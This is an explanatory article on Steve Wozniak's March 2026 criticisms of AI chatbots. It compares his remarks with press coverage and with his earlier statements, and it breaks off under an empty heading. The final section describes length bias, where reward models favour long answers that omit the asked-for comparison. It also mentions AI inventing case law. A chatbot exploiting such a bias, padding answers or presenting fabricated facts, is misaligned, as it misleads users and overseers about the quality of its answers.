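# Steve Wozniak's disappointment with AI: what he said and how his complaints hold up

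## What did Steve Wozniak say about AI in March 2026?

Steve Wozniak is an American engineer who founded Apple with Steve Jobs and Ronald Wayne in 1976 and designed its first two computers, the Apple I and the Apple II. He worked there until 1985, according to the Fortune article *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he’s ‘disappointed a lot’ by AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), and he no longer runs any part of the company. In March 2026, as Apple's 50th anniversary on April 1 approached, he gave television interviews to CNN and Fox Business. Both interviewers asked him about artificial intelligence, and he was unenthusiastic each time.

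Wozniak spoke only of "AI", but he described typing in questions and reading written replies, which suggests he used a chatbot. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that a company has trained further and packaged to hold a conversation. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and it writes its answers by predicting one piece after another. Wozniak did not tell either interviewer which chatbot he had tried or when, so it is unclear whether he used a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available at the time.

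### The CNN interview

Brianna Keilar interviewed Wozniak on CNN News Central on Monday, March 23, 2026, shortly after 2:30 p.m. Eastern time. CNN's transcript is titled *Tech Giant Apple to Celebrate 50 Years Since Company's Founding* (2026). It is a rush version, which CNN warns may change. A few words differ slightly in Gizmodo's *‘I Don’t Use AI Much’*, but the meaning is the same.

AI came up only in the second half. Before that, Keilar played a clip of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, saying he did not want people to look at a smartphone more than into someone's eyes. Wozniak replied that he had "disconnected from the technology quite a bit" and cared more for nature. He said he had given up Facebook after about three weeks because the scrolling felt like an addiction. These remarks were about phones and social media, though some of the coverage linked them to AI.

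Keilar then asked what excited him and what scared him about AI. He began with a joke that everybody is trying to make a brain, and the engineers who worked out how found that it "takes nine months". He used the same line on Fox Business, and TechRadar's *The biggest surprise of my recent San Francisco trip?* reports him telling it on another occasion, after he recalled working with people who struggled to model even small parts of the human brain. The joke therefore reflects a serious opinion, which he gave a minute later when Keilar asked about replacing humans.

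"I don't use AI much at all," he went on, though he had asked it a few questions as a test. In such a question, he explained, "one word is the key item, the direction I want to go", but AI responds with "a whole bunch of clear explanations" that stay on the subject and miss the thing he was interested in. He didn't give Keilar an example.

His next complaint was about style. He said he often reads things that "just sound too dry and too perfect" and wants something from a human being instead. "I'm disappointed a lot," he said. A reader with this complaint may dislike the prose itself or the idea that no person wrote it, and livelier prose would not resolve the second objection.

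Keilar then asked whether AI could get better and ultimately replace humans "in some regards". Wozniak said that everything will get better, but that he had "seen no sign yet" that anyone understands the brain well enough to build something that "has emotions, cares about things, wants to help others" and wants to be a good person. That answered a broader question than Keilar's. A machine could take over many of a person's tasks without any of those qualities, and Wozniak did not address whether AI could replace people in that more limited way.

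Wozniak conceded that AI might someday be really smart and understand a person the way another human would, though several outlets left this out of their headlines. "You can't say something can't happen though with technology," he told Keilar. His remaining doubt was that AI "hasn't lived a human life", and he thought living one is what lets people catch "those little nuances in the way you speak".

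### The Fox Business interview

Liz Claman interviewed Wozniak for about twelve minutes on her Fox Business program, *The Claman Countdown*. The fullest text of the conversation is *Steve Wozniak’s Warning* (2026), a machine-generated transcript on a website that collects interviews with executives. The transcript should be used with some caution because the website lists the wrong host, Maria Bartiromo, and gives the date as March 25.

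That date cannot be right. A German finance portal's copy of Fox's article about the interview, *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak says he's 'not a fan' of AI* (2026), is time-stamped 11:30 p.m. on March 23, or 6:30 p.m. in New York. MacDailyNews' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak is ‘not a fan’ of AI* (2026) quoted the same article on March 24. The narrator who introduced the segment also said the April 1 anniversary was "next week", which rules out the week before March 23. Both interviews therefore aired that Monday, within hours of each other.

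The wording of Wozniak's remarks is better supported than their date. Fox Business' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak says he's 'not a fan' of AI* prints three of his statements about AI, on human thinking, reliable content and dependence, and all three match the transcript. Rude Vulture's *Apple Co-founder* has a second, rougher transcription that includes passages Fox left out, and it agrees with the transcript on the substance of his remarks about honesty and about owning software.

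Claman first asked which principle from the early days of Apple Wozniak would embed in AI. He chose honesty, which he called "the highest principle of my life", and said, "Don't say things that sound good, say things that are real". He added that the speaker should know that they are real. He then made the remark about nine months.

Later she noted the joy he had taken in figuring things out, and asked whether there was almost a tragedy in AI doing so much of it for people. "Well, you become dependent on it," he said, then immediately added that people become dependent on calculators too. Fox's article includes the remark about dependence but omits the comparison with calculators. The comparison softens the warning considerably, because most people accepted calculators long ago, but Wozniak did not say how much weight he gave it. He went on to say that he would rather have "some human being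 like myself", who was thinking and aware of what he might feel.

This time he described his tests. He might ask what the difference is between two things, and the AI replies with "a whole bunch of useful details" about each, "but not what the difference is". Or he might ask how the difference came about. He said a person would know he wanted a story, but the AI gives well-written details about "the two A and B things". In Rude Vulture's transcription, he instead asks how "businesses" come about. That makes little sense next to A and B, so the machine-made transcript is probably more accurate here.

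Wozniak followed these examples with the sentences that most outlets quoted: "I want such reliable content every time," and then, "I am not a fan of AI." In context, "reliable" seems to mean that he can count on getting an answer to the question he asked. He did not cite any false answers. He had expressed his worry about truth several minutes earlier, in his advice about honesty, when he asked for statements that are real over statements that sound good. Research on chatbots treats answers that miss the question and answers that are false as separate problems, and he raised both.

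Claman also asked whether technology was making people dumber, citing the navigation app Waze and young people who cannot read a map. Wozniak said yes, and that personal computers "set that sort of thing in motion". He then turned to the software business. For the first two decades of personal computing, he said, buyers owned the product, set it up as they liked, and found that it ran the same way every day. Now, he said, "you don't own it. You are owned." He complained that people pay monthly for services whose suppliers move the buttons, remove features, and sometimes delete a customer's data over a missed bill.

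He did not mention AI in that answer, but the complaint is similar to the one he made about chatbots. He told Claman that he likes a few small games that run without the internet because "they actually always work the same", and he would presumably want the same consistency from a source of answers. Most people also use chatbots as online services that the supplier can change at any time, so his objection would apply to them too.

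### Five claims to test

The two interviews contain five claims about AI that evidence can support or undermine:

1. Chatbots miss the question. They return clear and relevant material but leave out the particular thing he asked for, such as the difference between A and B.
2. AI text is too dry and too perfect, and he would rather have something from a human being.
3. AI is unreliable. He cannot count on a useful answer every time, and he wants AI to offer only what is real and known.
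4. There is no sign yet of AI replacing a human being, because nobody understands the brain well enough and AI has not lived a human life. He accepts that this could change.
5. People become dependent on AI, as they did on calculators, and technology is weakening abilities that they used to have.

The list omits Wozniak's complaint about subscriptions because that complaint concerns software in general. He based the first claim on his own trials, which by his account amounted to a few questions, and the second on things he had read. This is good evidence that he was disappointed, but weak evidence about chatbots in general. The fourth and fifth claims are judgments about the brain and about society, which even a year of daily chatbot use might not settle.

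Wozniak did not call AI useless or dangerous in either interview, and he made no prediction about jobs. He sounded more alarmed in some remarks from earlier and later years, and warmer in others.

### What the press added

Most outlets quoted Wozniak accurately but made errors in their headlines and paraphrases. TechRadar's *‘I am not a fan of AI’* said he was not a fan of "the likes of ChatGPT and Claude", but he named no product on either program.

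Rogelberg made a subtler addition in the Fortune article. Wozniak told CNN that he often reads things that sound too dry, and the article inserted "[AI produces]" after "things". TechSpot also applied the complaint to AI-generated text, but without brackets to mark the addition. The inference is reasonable, since Keilar had asked about AI. But Wozniak hardly uses AI, so when he said he "often" reads such things, he may have been thinking partly of articles or messages that he only suspected a machine had written. This matters for the second claim because readers' opinions of a text can depend on who they believe wrote it. Rogelberg also opened with Wozniak's remark about having disconnected from technology, as if it introduced his views on AI, when he had been talking about phones and social media.

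The press misreported his answer about replacing humans the most. Tom's Guide's *'I am not a fan of AI'* (2026) claimed in its headline that he thinks AI "can't replace humans", although the article quoted him conceding that nobody can rule it out. Rude Vulture put "It Can't Replace People" in the headline of its account of the Fox interview, in which replacement never came up. ARY News' *Steve Wozniak says AI lacks real understanding and human emotion* (2026) reported that he was not convinced AI could even match human intelligence, but he had talked about emotions and caring, and had allowed that AI might one day be really smart.

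NDTV's *Apple Co-Founder Steve Wozniak 'Disappointed' By Current AI Capabilities* misreported the same answer as being about employment, saying he had seen no sign that AI was advanced enough to replace human workers. Keilar had mentioned the job market when she introduced the segment, but Wozniak did not discuss it. A summary at the top of the page, which NDTV labels as AI-made, repeats the mistake. The article then contrasts him with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had said on a podcast that "we've achieved AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning a machine that can learn and apply knowledge across as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Huang's example was an AI that might start a business with a sudden hit app. Wozniak was talking about a machine that cares about people, so the two men were hardly discussing the same thing.

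Fox Business gave a slightly inaccurate summary of Wozniak's complaint, describing it as one about "broad or unrelated information". He had said the details were useful and about the right two things. Tom's Guide was less accurate, reporting that he wanted data on how the AI arrived at its answer, when he had asked how the difference between the two things came about. These errors obscure his most testable claim, which is that the chatbot described A and then B without ever comparing them. That is a different fault from going off topic.

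### How unusual was he?

TechSpot presented Wozniak as an exception among technology leaders and listed several who disagree with him. Sundar Pichai of Google has said that AI will be bigger than the internet, and TechSpot attributes the same belief to Cook and the investor Ben Horowitz. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared the launch of ChatGPT to going from the bicycle to the steam engine. Bill Gates ranked AI alongside the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen declared that "AI will save the world". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI group, called public criticism of AI "mind-blowing", and Huang said that the negativity was hurting society.

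Wozniak's tone differs from the executives', but their statements barely conflict. The executives made large claims about AI's place in history, and most of them work for companies that sell AI or invest in it. Wozniak described the answers he got when he asked AI a question. A technology could matter as much as the internet and still answer "What is the difference between A and B?" badly.

Contrary to TechSpot, Rogelberg argued that a number of leaders share Wozniak's skepticism. His main evidence was a survey of "more than 6,000" senior executives, nearly 70% of whom used AI at work for less than an hour a week. The original study, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), reports the number of executives as nearly 6,000.

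The researchers surveyed four existing panels of business executives, run by the Atlanta Federal Reserve in the United States, the Bank of England in Britain, the Bundesbank in Germany and Macquarie University in Australia. They asked all four panels the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The American and British panels recruit by telephone, confirm each person's position and do not pay participants. This is a strength because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

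One question asked how often the respondents personally used AI in a typical working week. Yotzov and colleagues report these answers:

| Personal use of AI in a typical working week | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 28% |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% |
| More than 5 hours | 7% |

Fortune's "nearly 70%" is the sum of the first two rows, so it includes the 28% who used no AI, though the article's phrasing could make them seem like two separate groups. To estimate an average, the researchers counted the four answers as 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours. That gives 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.07 × 7.5, or about 1.45 hours, which they report as 1.5. The national averages ranged from 1.4 hours in Britain and Germany to 1.7 in the United States.

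By this measure, Wozniak's light use of AI was ordinary for the time. Someone who had only tried a few questions would fall in one of the first two rows, along with 69% of the executives. American employees also used AI lightly. Those who answered the same question in December 2025 averaged about 1.8 hours a week.

However, light use is weak evidence of skepticism. The researchers did not ask executives whether AI had disappointed them, and a person may rarely use a tool because they lack time or have an assistant who uses it for them. The executives' answers about their own firms suggest more patience than doubt. About 89% reported that AI had made no difference to productivity over the past three years, but on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three.

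Their use of AI was also growing quickly. In the British panel, the only one with earlier figures, the share of executives who used no AI fell from 45% in early 2025 to 25% the following winter, and average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Rogelberg acknowledged the trend and cited a Gallup poll in which 69% of leaders had used AI in the last quarter of 2025, up from less than 40% in mid-2023. The executives finished answering by January 2026, two months before Wozniak spoke. If use kept growing at a similar rate to Britain's, the figures were already somewhat low when Fortune printed them.

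## Had he said this before, and what has he said since?

Wozniak has complained since at least 2012 that machines miss the point of his questions. He was talking then about Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, which he had used and admired as another company's app before Apple bought it. According to NBC Bay Area, he told the Times Union that the early Siri could name California's five biggest lakes and list prime numbers greater than 87. He gave Apple's version a big thumbs down, saying that the question about lakes now brought him lakefront properties and the question about prime numbers brought him prime rib.

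### The extra word

These examples resemble his complaint to CNN in 2026 that "one word is the key item" in a question and AI overlooks it. Siri seems to have picked up "lakes" and "prime" but ignored "largest" and "numbers", the words that specified what he wanted. Siri's answers were on the wrong subject, though, and anyone could see that prime rib was a mistake. The AI he tried in 2026 stayed on the right subject but left out the difference he had asked about, which a user could easily miss because the answer looks complete.

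Wozniak told the lakes story again at a Samsung event in San Jose, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Apple Cofounder Steve Wozniak on Smart Watches, Motivating Engineers, Siri, and More*. This time Siri answered with a list of lakeside real estate developers. At the same event he said of June 29, 1975, the date many histories give for the first working Apple I prototype, "I actually made up that date and just kept repeating it." His anecdotes are therefore better read as illustrations of what bothers him than as records of a test.

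In June 2024, Wozniak made the complaint in almost the same terms he would use in 2026. Bloomberg had asked him about Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that Apple had just demonstrated for its devices. According to PhoneArena's *What did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak think about Apple Intelligence?*, he said that Siri handled simple requests, but that "one extra word" could give it trouble even when any human would understand. He also said he used Siri an "awful lot", but less than two years later he told CNN that he hardly uses AI. His habits may have changed, or he may not count Siri as AI.

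He was hopeful about the new features, which he said would save him a lot of time if they worked. But "a demo always looks good", he said, and he wanted to try them himself before giving an opinion. He judged AI in 2026 the same way, by typing in a few questions of his own.

### From "no question" to "not a prayer"

His opinion on whether machines will overtake people has changed far more. In March 2015 he told the Australian Financial Review, "Computers are going to take over from humans, no question," as Entis reported in *The Future of AI Is ‘Scary and Very Bad for People’* (2015). Recent advances had persuaded him that Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who expects machines to surpass human intelligence within decades, might be right. Wozniak feared that the machines would think faster than people and "get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently". He wondered whether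 people would become the gods, the family pets, or "ants that get stepped on".

In June 2015, Wozniak told a technology conference in Austin, Texas, "So I got over my fear that we'd be replaced by computers," according to Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*. He still expected machines to be in charge one day, but he now thought this was hundreds of years away and would turn out well. He argued that machines that clever would know they had to preserve nature, including people, and would treat humans roughly as humans treat dogs.

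He later gave up the prediction. In 2016, MacSurfer's *Apple's Siri can't even understand Woz* reported him saying that computers would not become smarter than humans because "we're at the end of Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. He gave the same reason in an undated Business Insider report, *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says he's not concerned about AI anymore*, and added that even a machine that could out-think people would lack the intuition to ask itself what to do next. If machines did somehow become independent thinkers, he expected them to be "partners of humans".

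The first of these reasons has held up badly, because developers can train a model on many chips at once and do not need a single chip to get faster. Kahn noted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) that the capability of recent AI had tended to increase with the size of a model and the number of specialized chips used to train it. The argument from intuition does not depend on hardware, and Wozniak has kept making versions of it.

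Wozniak's "not a prayer" also belongs to these later years. It was his answer at the Samsung event, where he asked whether computers would take over from mankind. IEEE Spectrum's report is undated, but in it Wozniak says he has Apple Pay on his watch, and the Apple Watch went on sale in April 2015. He therefore said it after "no question", reversing his view but speaking just as emphatically. He was still firm in October 2018, when he told a conference in Orlando that for machines to take over, every machine would have to talk to every other machine, and "it isn't going to happen", as TechRadar's *Steve Wozniak* reported.

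Wozniak described the reversal in a 2023 talk for the cloud computing company Civo. In the transcript, *Keynote with Steve Wozniak*, he recalls reading Kurzweil's argument that computers would soon match the brain in processing and memory. He believed for "about three years" that they would have consciousness and feelings. He used to ask audiences to imagine a company with no humans opening across the street from Apple and outperforming it. When Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced similar fears, he felt he was in good company. Then his son convinced him that he was wrong, and that people were just building new technology to help themselves.

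This account fits the record fairly well. The company without humans is recognizably the fear he described in March 2015, when he also cited Musk and Hawking. But the reason he gives has varied. In Austin he said that clever machines would be kind, in 2016 he pointed to the limits of chips, and in 2023 he pointed to his son. He may have had all three in mind, but they support different conclusions, since kind machines could still be in charge.

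Wozniak also gave his best argument for his doubt in the Civo talk. In high school he wrote a program for the Knight's Tour, a chess puzzle in which a knight must land on every square exactly once. The program tried a route until it got stuck, then backed up and tried another. It produced nothing, and he worked out that finding every solution would take 10<sup>27</sup> years. A computer running a million steps a second was useless for the task until a person found a better method. He concluded that speed and memory do not add up to intelligence, which is a fair objection to Kurzweil's comparison. But the example doesn't show whether a machine could find the better method itself. Wozniak assumed it could not, and said a computer only follows our instructions.

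### ChatGPT and the call for a pause

Wozniak's first reported opinion of a modern chatbot was more favorable than the one he gave in 2026. On February 10, 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told CNBC that he found it impressive and "useful to humans as all computer technology", but that it could make "horrible mistakes by not knowing what humanness is". Prakash (2023), in *Tech leaders from Google search boss Prabhakar Raghavan to Apple cofounder Steve*, reported this alongside a warning from Google's head of search about "hallucination", meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact. Wozniak gave a broader explanation, tracing the mistakes to a lack of human experience, as he did again on CNN three years later.

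In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more regulation of AI. According to Kahn, more than 1,100 people signed it, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and academics would use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies refused. They did not define "powerful" or explain how anyone would verify that training had stopped.

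In early May, Pring (2023), in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn’t scared of A.I*, reported that Wozniak feared "horrible people" using AI for "evil things" more than he feared AI itself. On May 8 he told the BBC that AI would make it easier for "bad actors" to trick others about who they are, and that a human should take responsibility for whatever AI generates. Taylor (2023), in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says a human needs to be held responsible*, also reported that he called for regulation of large technology companies, which he said "feel [as if] they can kind of get away with anything". But he also said "We can't stop the technology," and he expected "the forces that drive for money" to win.

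That can be consistent with his call for a halt six weeks earlier. A six-month pause would not have stopped the technology for good, and people often sign petitions they expect to fail.

The second letter, published by the same institute on October 22, 2025, went further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* describes this as AI that can do things better than even human experts. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause, it had no time limit, but it covered only a kind of AI that did not yet exist. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports almost 65,000 signatures, despite its headline, and lists Wozniak among the business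 leaders without giving his reasons.

### Can a disappointed user sign such letters?

The 2023 letter that Wozniak signed described systems such as GPT-4 as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that the letter was presented as a warning about the dangers of AI but added to the hype. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agreed about the hype and suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to regulate. He thought the real danger was that existing models would make mistakes that cost people money or hurt them. Wozniak had just complained about ChatGPT's horrible mistakes, so he might have been expected to side with Narayanan.

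But the letter also asked developers to spend the pause making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent" and trustworthy, and Wozniak wanted the same things. It warned about misinformation too, and his own warnings that May were about deception.

Wozniak's position in 2023 was consistent, because a program can deceive people without being intelligent. To impersonate someone, it only has to sound right, and he has never denied that AI does. In a 2026 interview, Pictet's *Technology legend Steve Wozniak surveys the IT landscape*, he said that people "mistake proper grammar for intelligence", and that they trust AI because it seems to come "from a human mouth". On this view, sounding intelligent without being so makes a chatbot disappointing to careful readers and dangerous to careless ones.

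The 2025 statement is harder to reconcile with his view that superintelligence has "not a prayer" of happening, but a person who thinks it unlikely can still favor a ban. A ban would do little harm if superintelligence is impossible, and it might prevent a disaster if it is possible. That reasoning holds as long as superintelligence might be possible, and Wozniak told CNN five months later that nobody can rule such things out in technology. He had also told Civo in 2023 that "we're never gonna let it overtake us anyway", so part of his confidence rested on people refusing to allow it, and a ban is one way to do that.

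The signatures are consistent with his disappointment but not with his flat denials in earlier years. By 2025, either he was less certain than he had been at the Samsung event, or he was willing to support precautions against something he thought would never happen.

### Two months before CNN

Wozniak had already made most of his March 2026 points in a talk at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania on January 29. There he repeated the joke about a brain taking nine months, which he had told at Civo in 2023. Government Technology's *Steve Wozniak Calls for AI Regulation at Lehigh University Event* reported that he wanted something that felt like a real person and "cries when a dog gets rescued". Islam and Kramer (2026), in *Steve Wozniak discusses Silicon Valley’s evolution, AI at Compelling Perspectives*, wrote that he urged people to question everything AI produces and was glad Apple had been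 slower to adopt it. He had reacted more warmly to Apple's demonstrations in 2024.

At Lehigh he also proposed that users be able to click on any sentence a chatbot writes and see where the information came from. He didn't mention this idea in the CNN and Fox Business interviews. He doubted that companies would agree to it, because of the "illegality" he saw in how they had trained their models. Islam and Kramer reported a related complaint, that AI takes material from existing sources without crediting its creators.

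He also had some praise for AI. In an interview in Lehigh University's *Alumni Bulletin* (2026), he called it "good for collaboration" and said it could give people a lot of ideas. He told the audience that AI is like a reporter and the human has to be the editor. On jobs, he said "Humans are not getting displaced," according to LehighValleyNews.com's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak talks tech history, AI future* (2026). He based this on a friend who programs with Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. The friend found that Copilot sometimes managed a small task and sometimes got it wrong, and that fixing the result took about as much effort as doing the work by hand. One friend's experience with one product is weak evidence for a claim about workers in general.

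The Lehigh talk shows that Wozniak was repeating familiar material to a much larger audience on CNN and Fox Business, rather than suddenly turning against AI as the headlines suggested.

### Cheers in Michigan and scams in Zurich

His next widely reported comment got a warmer reception than any of the others. At the start of May 2026, he told graduates of Grand Valley State University in Michigan, which gave him an honorary doctorate, "We have AI today – you all have AI: actual intelligence," according to WGVU's *The Woz at GVSU*. Nautilus' *Finally a Commencement Speech That Gets AI Right* (2026) dates the speech to May 1 and PC Gamer's *Apple legend Steve Wozniak makes history again* dates it to May 2, possibly because there were three ceremonies.

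The university's president, Philomena Mantella, was sitting on the stage. In *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak’s affirmation of humans over AI. Leaders, pay attention*, Mantella (2026) wrote that "the arena erupted" and described full-throated cheering from thousands of graduates. She had reason to praise her own ceremony, but Nautilus also reported applause and cheers.

At other commencements that season, graduates loudly booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for saying that AI would transform every part of their lives, and heckled a real estate executive who called it "the next industrial revolution". PC Gamer suggested that Wozniak may have been the first commencement speaker to bring up AI and get a positive response.

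However, Schmidt and the executive praised AI to people who were about to look for work, while Wozniak mentioned it to praise the graduates. Slashdot's *Steve Wozniak Tells Graduates They All Have 'AI': Actual Intelligence* (2026) quotes his brief description of AI as one of many attempts to create a brain, this time by repeating a routine a trillion times. The cheers are good evidence of how those graduates felt about AI that spring, but not of whether he is right about it.

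Around the same time, he said at an event in San Francisco that artificial general intelligence might in theory have a heart and emotions, but "I don't believe we'll hit AGI". TechRadar reported that he also joked about his 2015 fear that machines might take people as pets, saying he had started feeding his dogs fillet steak in case he was wrong about AGI.

He went on to Zurich for a conference that its organizer, A3F, had scheduled to begin on May 6. The recording came out on June 16. According to a summary by CEOInterviews.AI in *Steve Wozniak* (2026), he said again that language models often fail to answer his questions directly, and argued that AI will not replace workers because people must check what it produces. The summary also lists $400,000 that his relatives lost in AI-assisted scams. If it is accurate, his relatives have since fallen victim to the kind of trickery he warned the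 BBC about in 2023.

His last dated remarks of any length on AI appear to be those he made in Zurich. In August 2026 he appeared at the Vintage Computer Festival West and gave the educator Liza Loop a replica of the Apple I. CEOInterviews.AI's profile of him describes his remarks there as about Apple's early history and mentions none about AI.

### What has stayed the same and what has moved

The steadiest of his views is that the word "intelligence" is a mistake. He has made the point in nearly the same words for years:

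| Occasion | What he said |
|---|---|
| Samsung event, after April 2015 | "I don't like intelligence. That implies thinking" |
| Civo talk, 2023 | "I agree with the A. I don't agree with the I." |
| Lehigh University, January 2026 | "I believe in the A, not the I" |
| Pictet interview, 2026 | "the 'A' part is correct, but it isn't intelligent" |

He usually supports it by arguing that nobody knows how the brain works. He studied psychology when he returned to college after Apple made him famous. He told Civo that researchers still cannot locate a memory in the brain the way an engineer can trace a wire in a circuit. In the Pictet interview, he suggested "algorithmic intelligence" as a better name.

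His concern with honesty has also lasted. At another Civo conference, in San Francisco, he cited lawyers who had relied on case law that an AI had made up, The Stack reported. He told Pictet that AI's answers sound real "in the same way as a dream seems real". His remedy has become more specific. In 2023 he wanted regulation to hold companies to account, and by 2026 he was asking mainly for citations and for disclosure of what companies had trained their models on. He also asked Pictet how anyone could regulate something nobody can clearly define. A disclosure rule partly avoids that problem, since a company can list its training data without defining intelligence.

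His enthusiasm for the products has cooled. ChatGPT impressed him in 2023 and Apple's demonstrations excited him in 2024, but in March 2026 he told Fox Business that he was not a fan. He still saw a use for AI that year, describing it to a Las Vegas conference as a collaborative tool and not a replacement for human thinking, according to Fierce Network's *I became a prankster because I was too shy*.

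Wozniak has contradicted himself on whether machines will overtake people. In March 2015 he said computers were certain to take over, but in 2026 he doubted they would ever equal a person. He has openly admitted changing his mind, so the contradiction doesn't discredit him, but his confidence on the subject should count for less, whichever side he takes. He had turned against the idea of a takeover by 2018, four years before ChatGPT existed, so poor answers from a chatbot cannot have changed his mind.

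## Why do chatbots talk around a question instead of answering it?

Wozniak complained on Fox Business that when he asked AI for the difference between two things, it described each of them instead. His was a contrastive question, meaning one about how two things differ, or why one thing happened and not another. A chatbot can get every fact right and still fail to answer such a question, because describing each thing separately doesn't state how they differ.

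### What a good answer must contain

Suppose someone asks for the difference between a modem and a router. A bad answer might say that a modem plugs into a cable or phone line, comes in several speeds and has a row of status lights. It might add that a router has antennas, often includes parental controls and works best in the middle of the house. These facts are useful and relevant, but the reader still cannot tell why a home might need both.

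A good answer would be "A modem connects your home to the internet. A router shares that connection among your devices." It compares the two boxes by the job each one does, so the reader can see how they differ. The bad answer gives the speed of one and the antennas of the other, and more details of that kind wouldn't make it a comparison.

Wozniak's other test question was about the cause of a difference. In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that to explain why one thing happened and not another, a person must name a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. Suppose two flatmates spend an evening with a sick friend, and only the one who hasn't had a flu shot catches the flu. The evening helps explain why she fell ill, but it can't explain why she did and he didn't, because both of them were there. Her not having had the shot can explain that difference.

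In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology. He concluded that people who ask "why" usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. He also found that they expect to hear the one or two causes that matter to them rather than a complete list. For the modem and the router, the explanation Wozniak wanted might be that early home users had one computer on a phone line and needed only a modem, but households with several devices later needed a router to share the connection.

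A good answer therefore has to compare the two things in the same respect, and in the one the person cares about. The way developers train chatbots can make them less likely to give such a comparison, and the wording of the question often doesn't make clear which respect matters to the person.

### How training can favor the longer answer

A language model is first trained to predict text, which gives it facts and fluency but does not teach it to answer questions. Much explanatory writing covers subjects one at a time under separate headings, so a model trained to continue such text may well do the same.

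The next stage, post-training, teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people rate highly. Developers typically start by collecting questions with example answers and training the model to imitate those answers. The model learns their form as well as their content, including any habit of giving an overview where a sentence would do.

In the stage after that, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer in each pair people preferred. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. If r<sub>a</sub> and r<sub>b</sub> are the scores of answers a and b, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers a is:

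P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r<sub>a</sub> − r<sub>b</sub>)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and the chance rises toward 100% as a's lead grows. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Then they have the chatbot write new answers and train it to write more answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

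The reward model's weakness is that it gives each answer a single number. If people choose longer answers somewhat more often, for any reason, the model can learn to add points for length. The tendency of human raters and reward models to score longer answers higher, regardless of content, is called length bias.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reward is the answer's quality plus 0.002 for every word. A 40-word answer that states the difference between A and B has a quality of 1.0 and scores 1.0 + 0.08 = 1.08. A 400-word answer that describes A and B without comparing them has a quality of 0.6 but scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. By the formula, the long answer should win 58% of comparisons, instead of the 40% it would win on quality alone.

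At these rates, any answer of quality 0.6 scores higher than the good short one if it is longer than 240 words. Training then moves the chatbot toward long descriptions, even though no developer asked for length and every rater may have wanted to be told the difference.

Length bias lets a chatbot leave the difference out and still score well, because many correct details can make up for the omission. The bias doesn't force the omission, since a 400-word answer could state the difference in its first line and score even higher.

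### How strong was the bias?

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the apparent benefit of this training came from longer answers. They used a small language model, Llama-7B, and three collections of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes from a technical question site, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences.

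They sorted the answers by length and compared answers of similar length from before and after the training to measure how much of the rise in reward remained after accounting for length. They also repeated the training with the reward model replaced by a formula based only on length. It gave the most points to answers close to a target number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

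| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the untrained version, with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the untrained version, with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the dataset closest to what Wozniak was doing, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. A formula that didn't use the content of an answer did about as well as a reward model trained on human choices.

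OpenAI models stood in for people as judges in these contests, and such judges may themselves favor long answers. Length also doesn't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the untrained version, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though it was longer on average than the answers from the model trained on length alone. Training for length evidently changed something else about the answers, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

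People chose longer answers only slightly more often than shorter ones, but the reward models exaggerated this preference. On WebGPT, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.72. Balancing the data so that long and short answers won equally often removed the correlation. But the reward model then picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, so it had learned little besides length.

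### What developers have done about it

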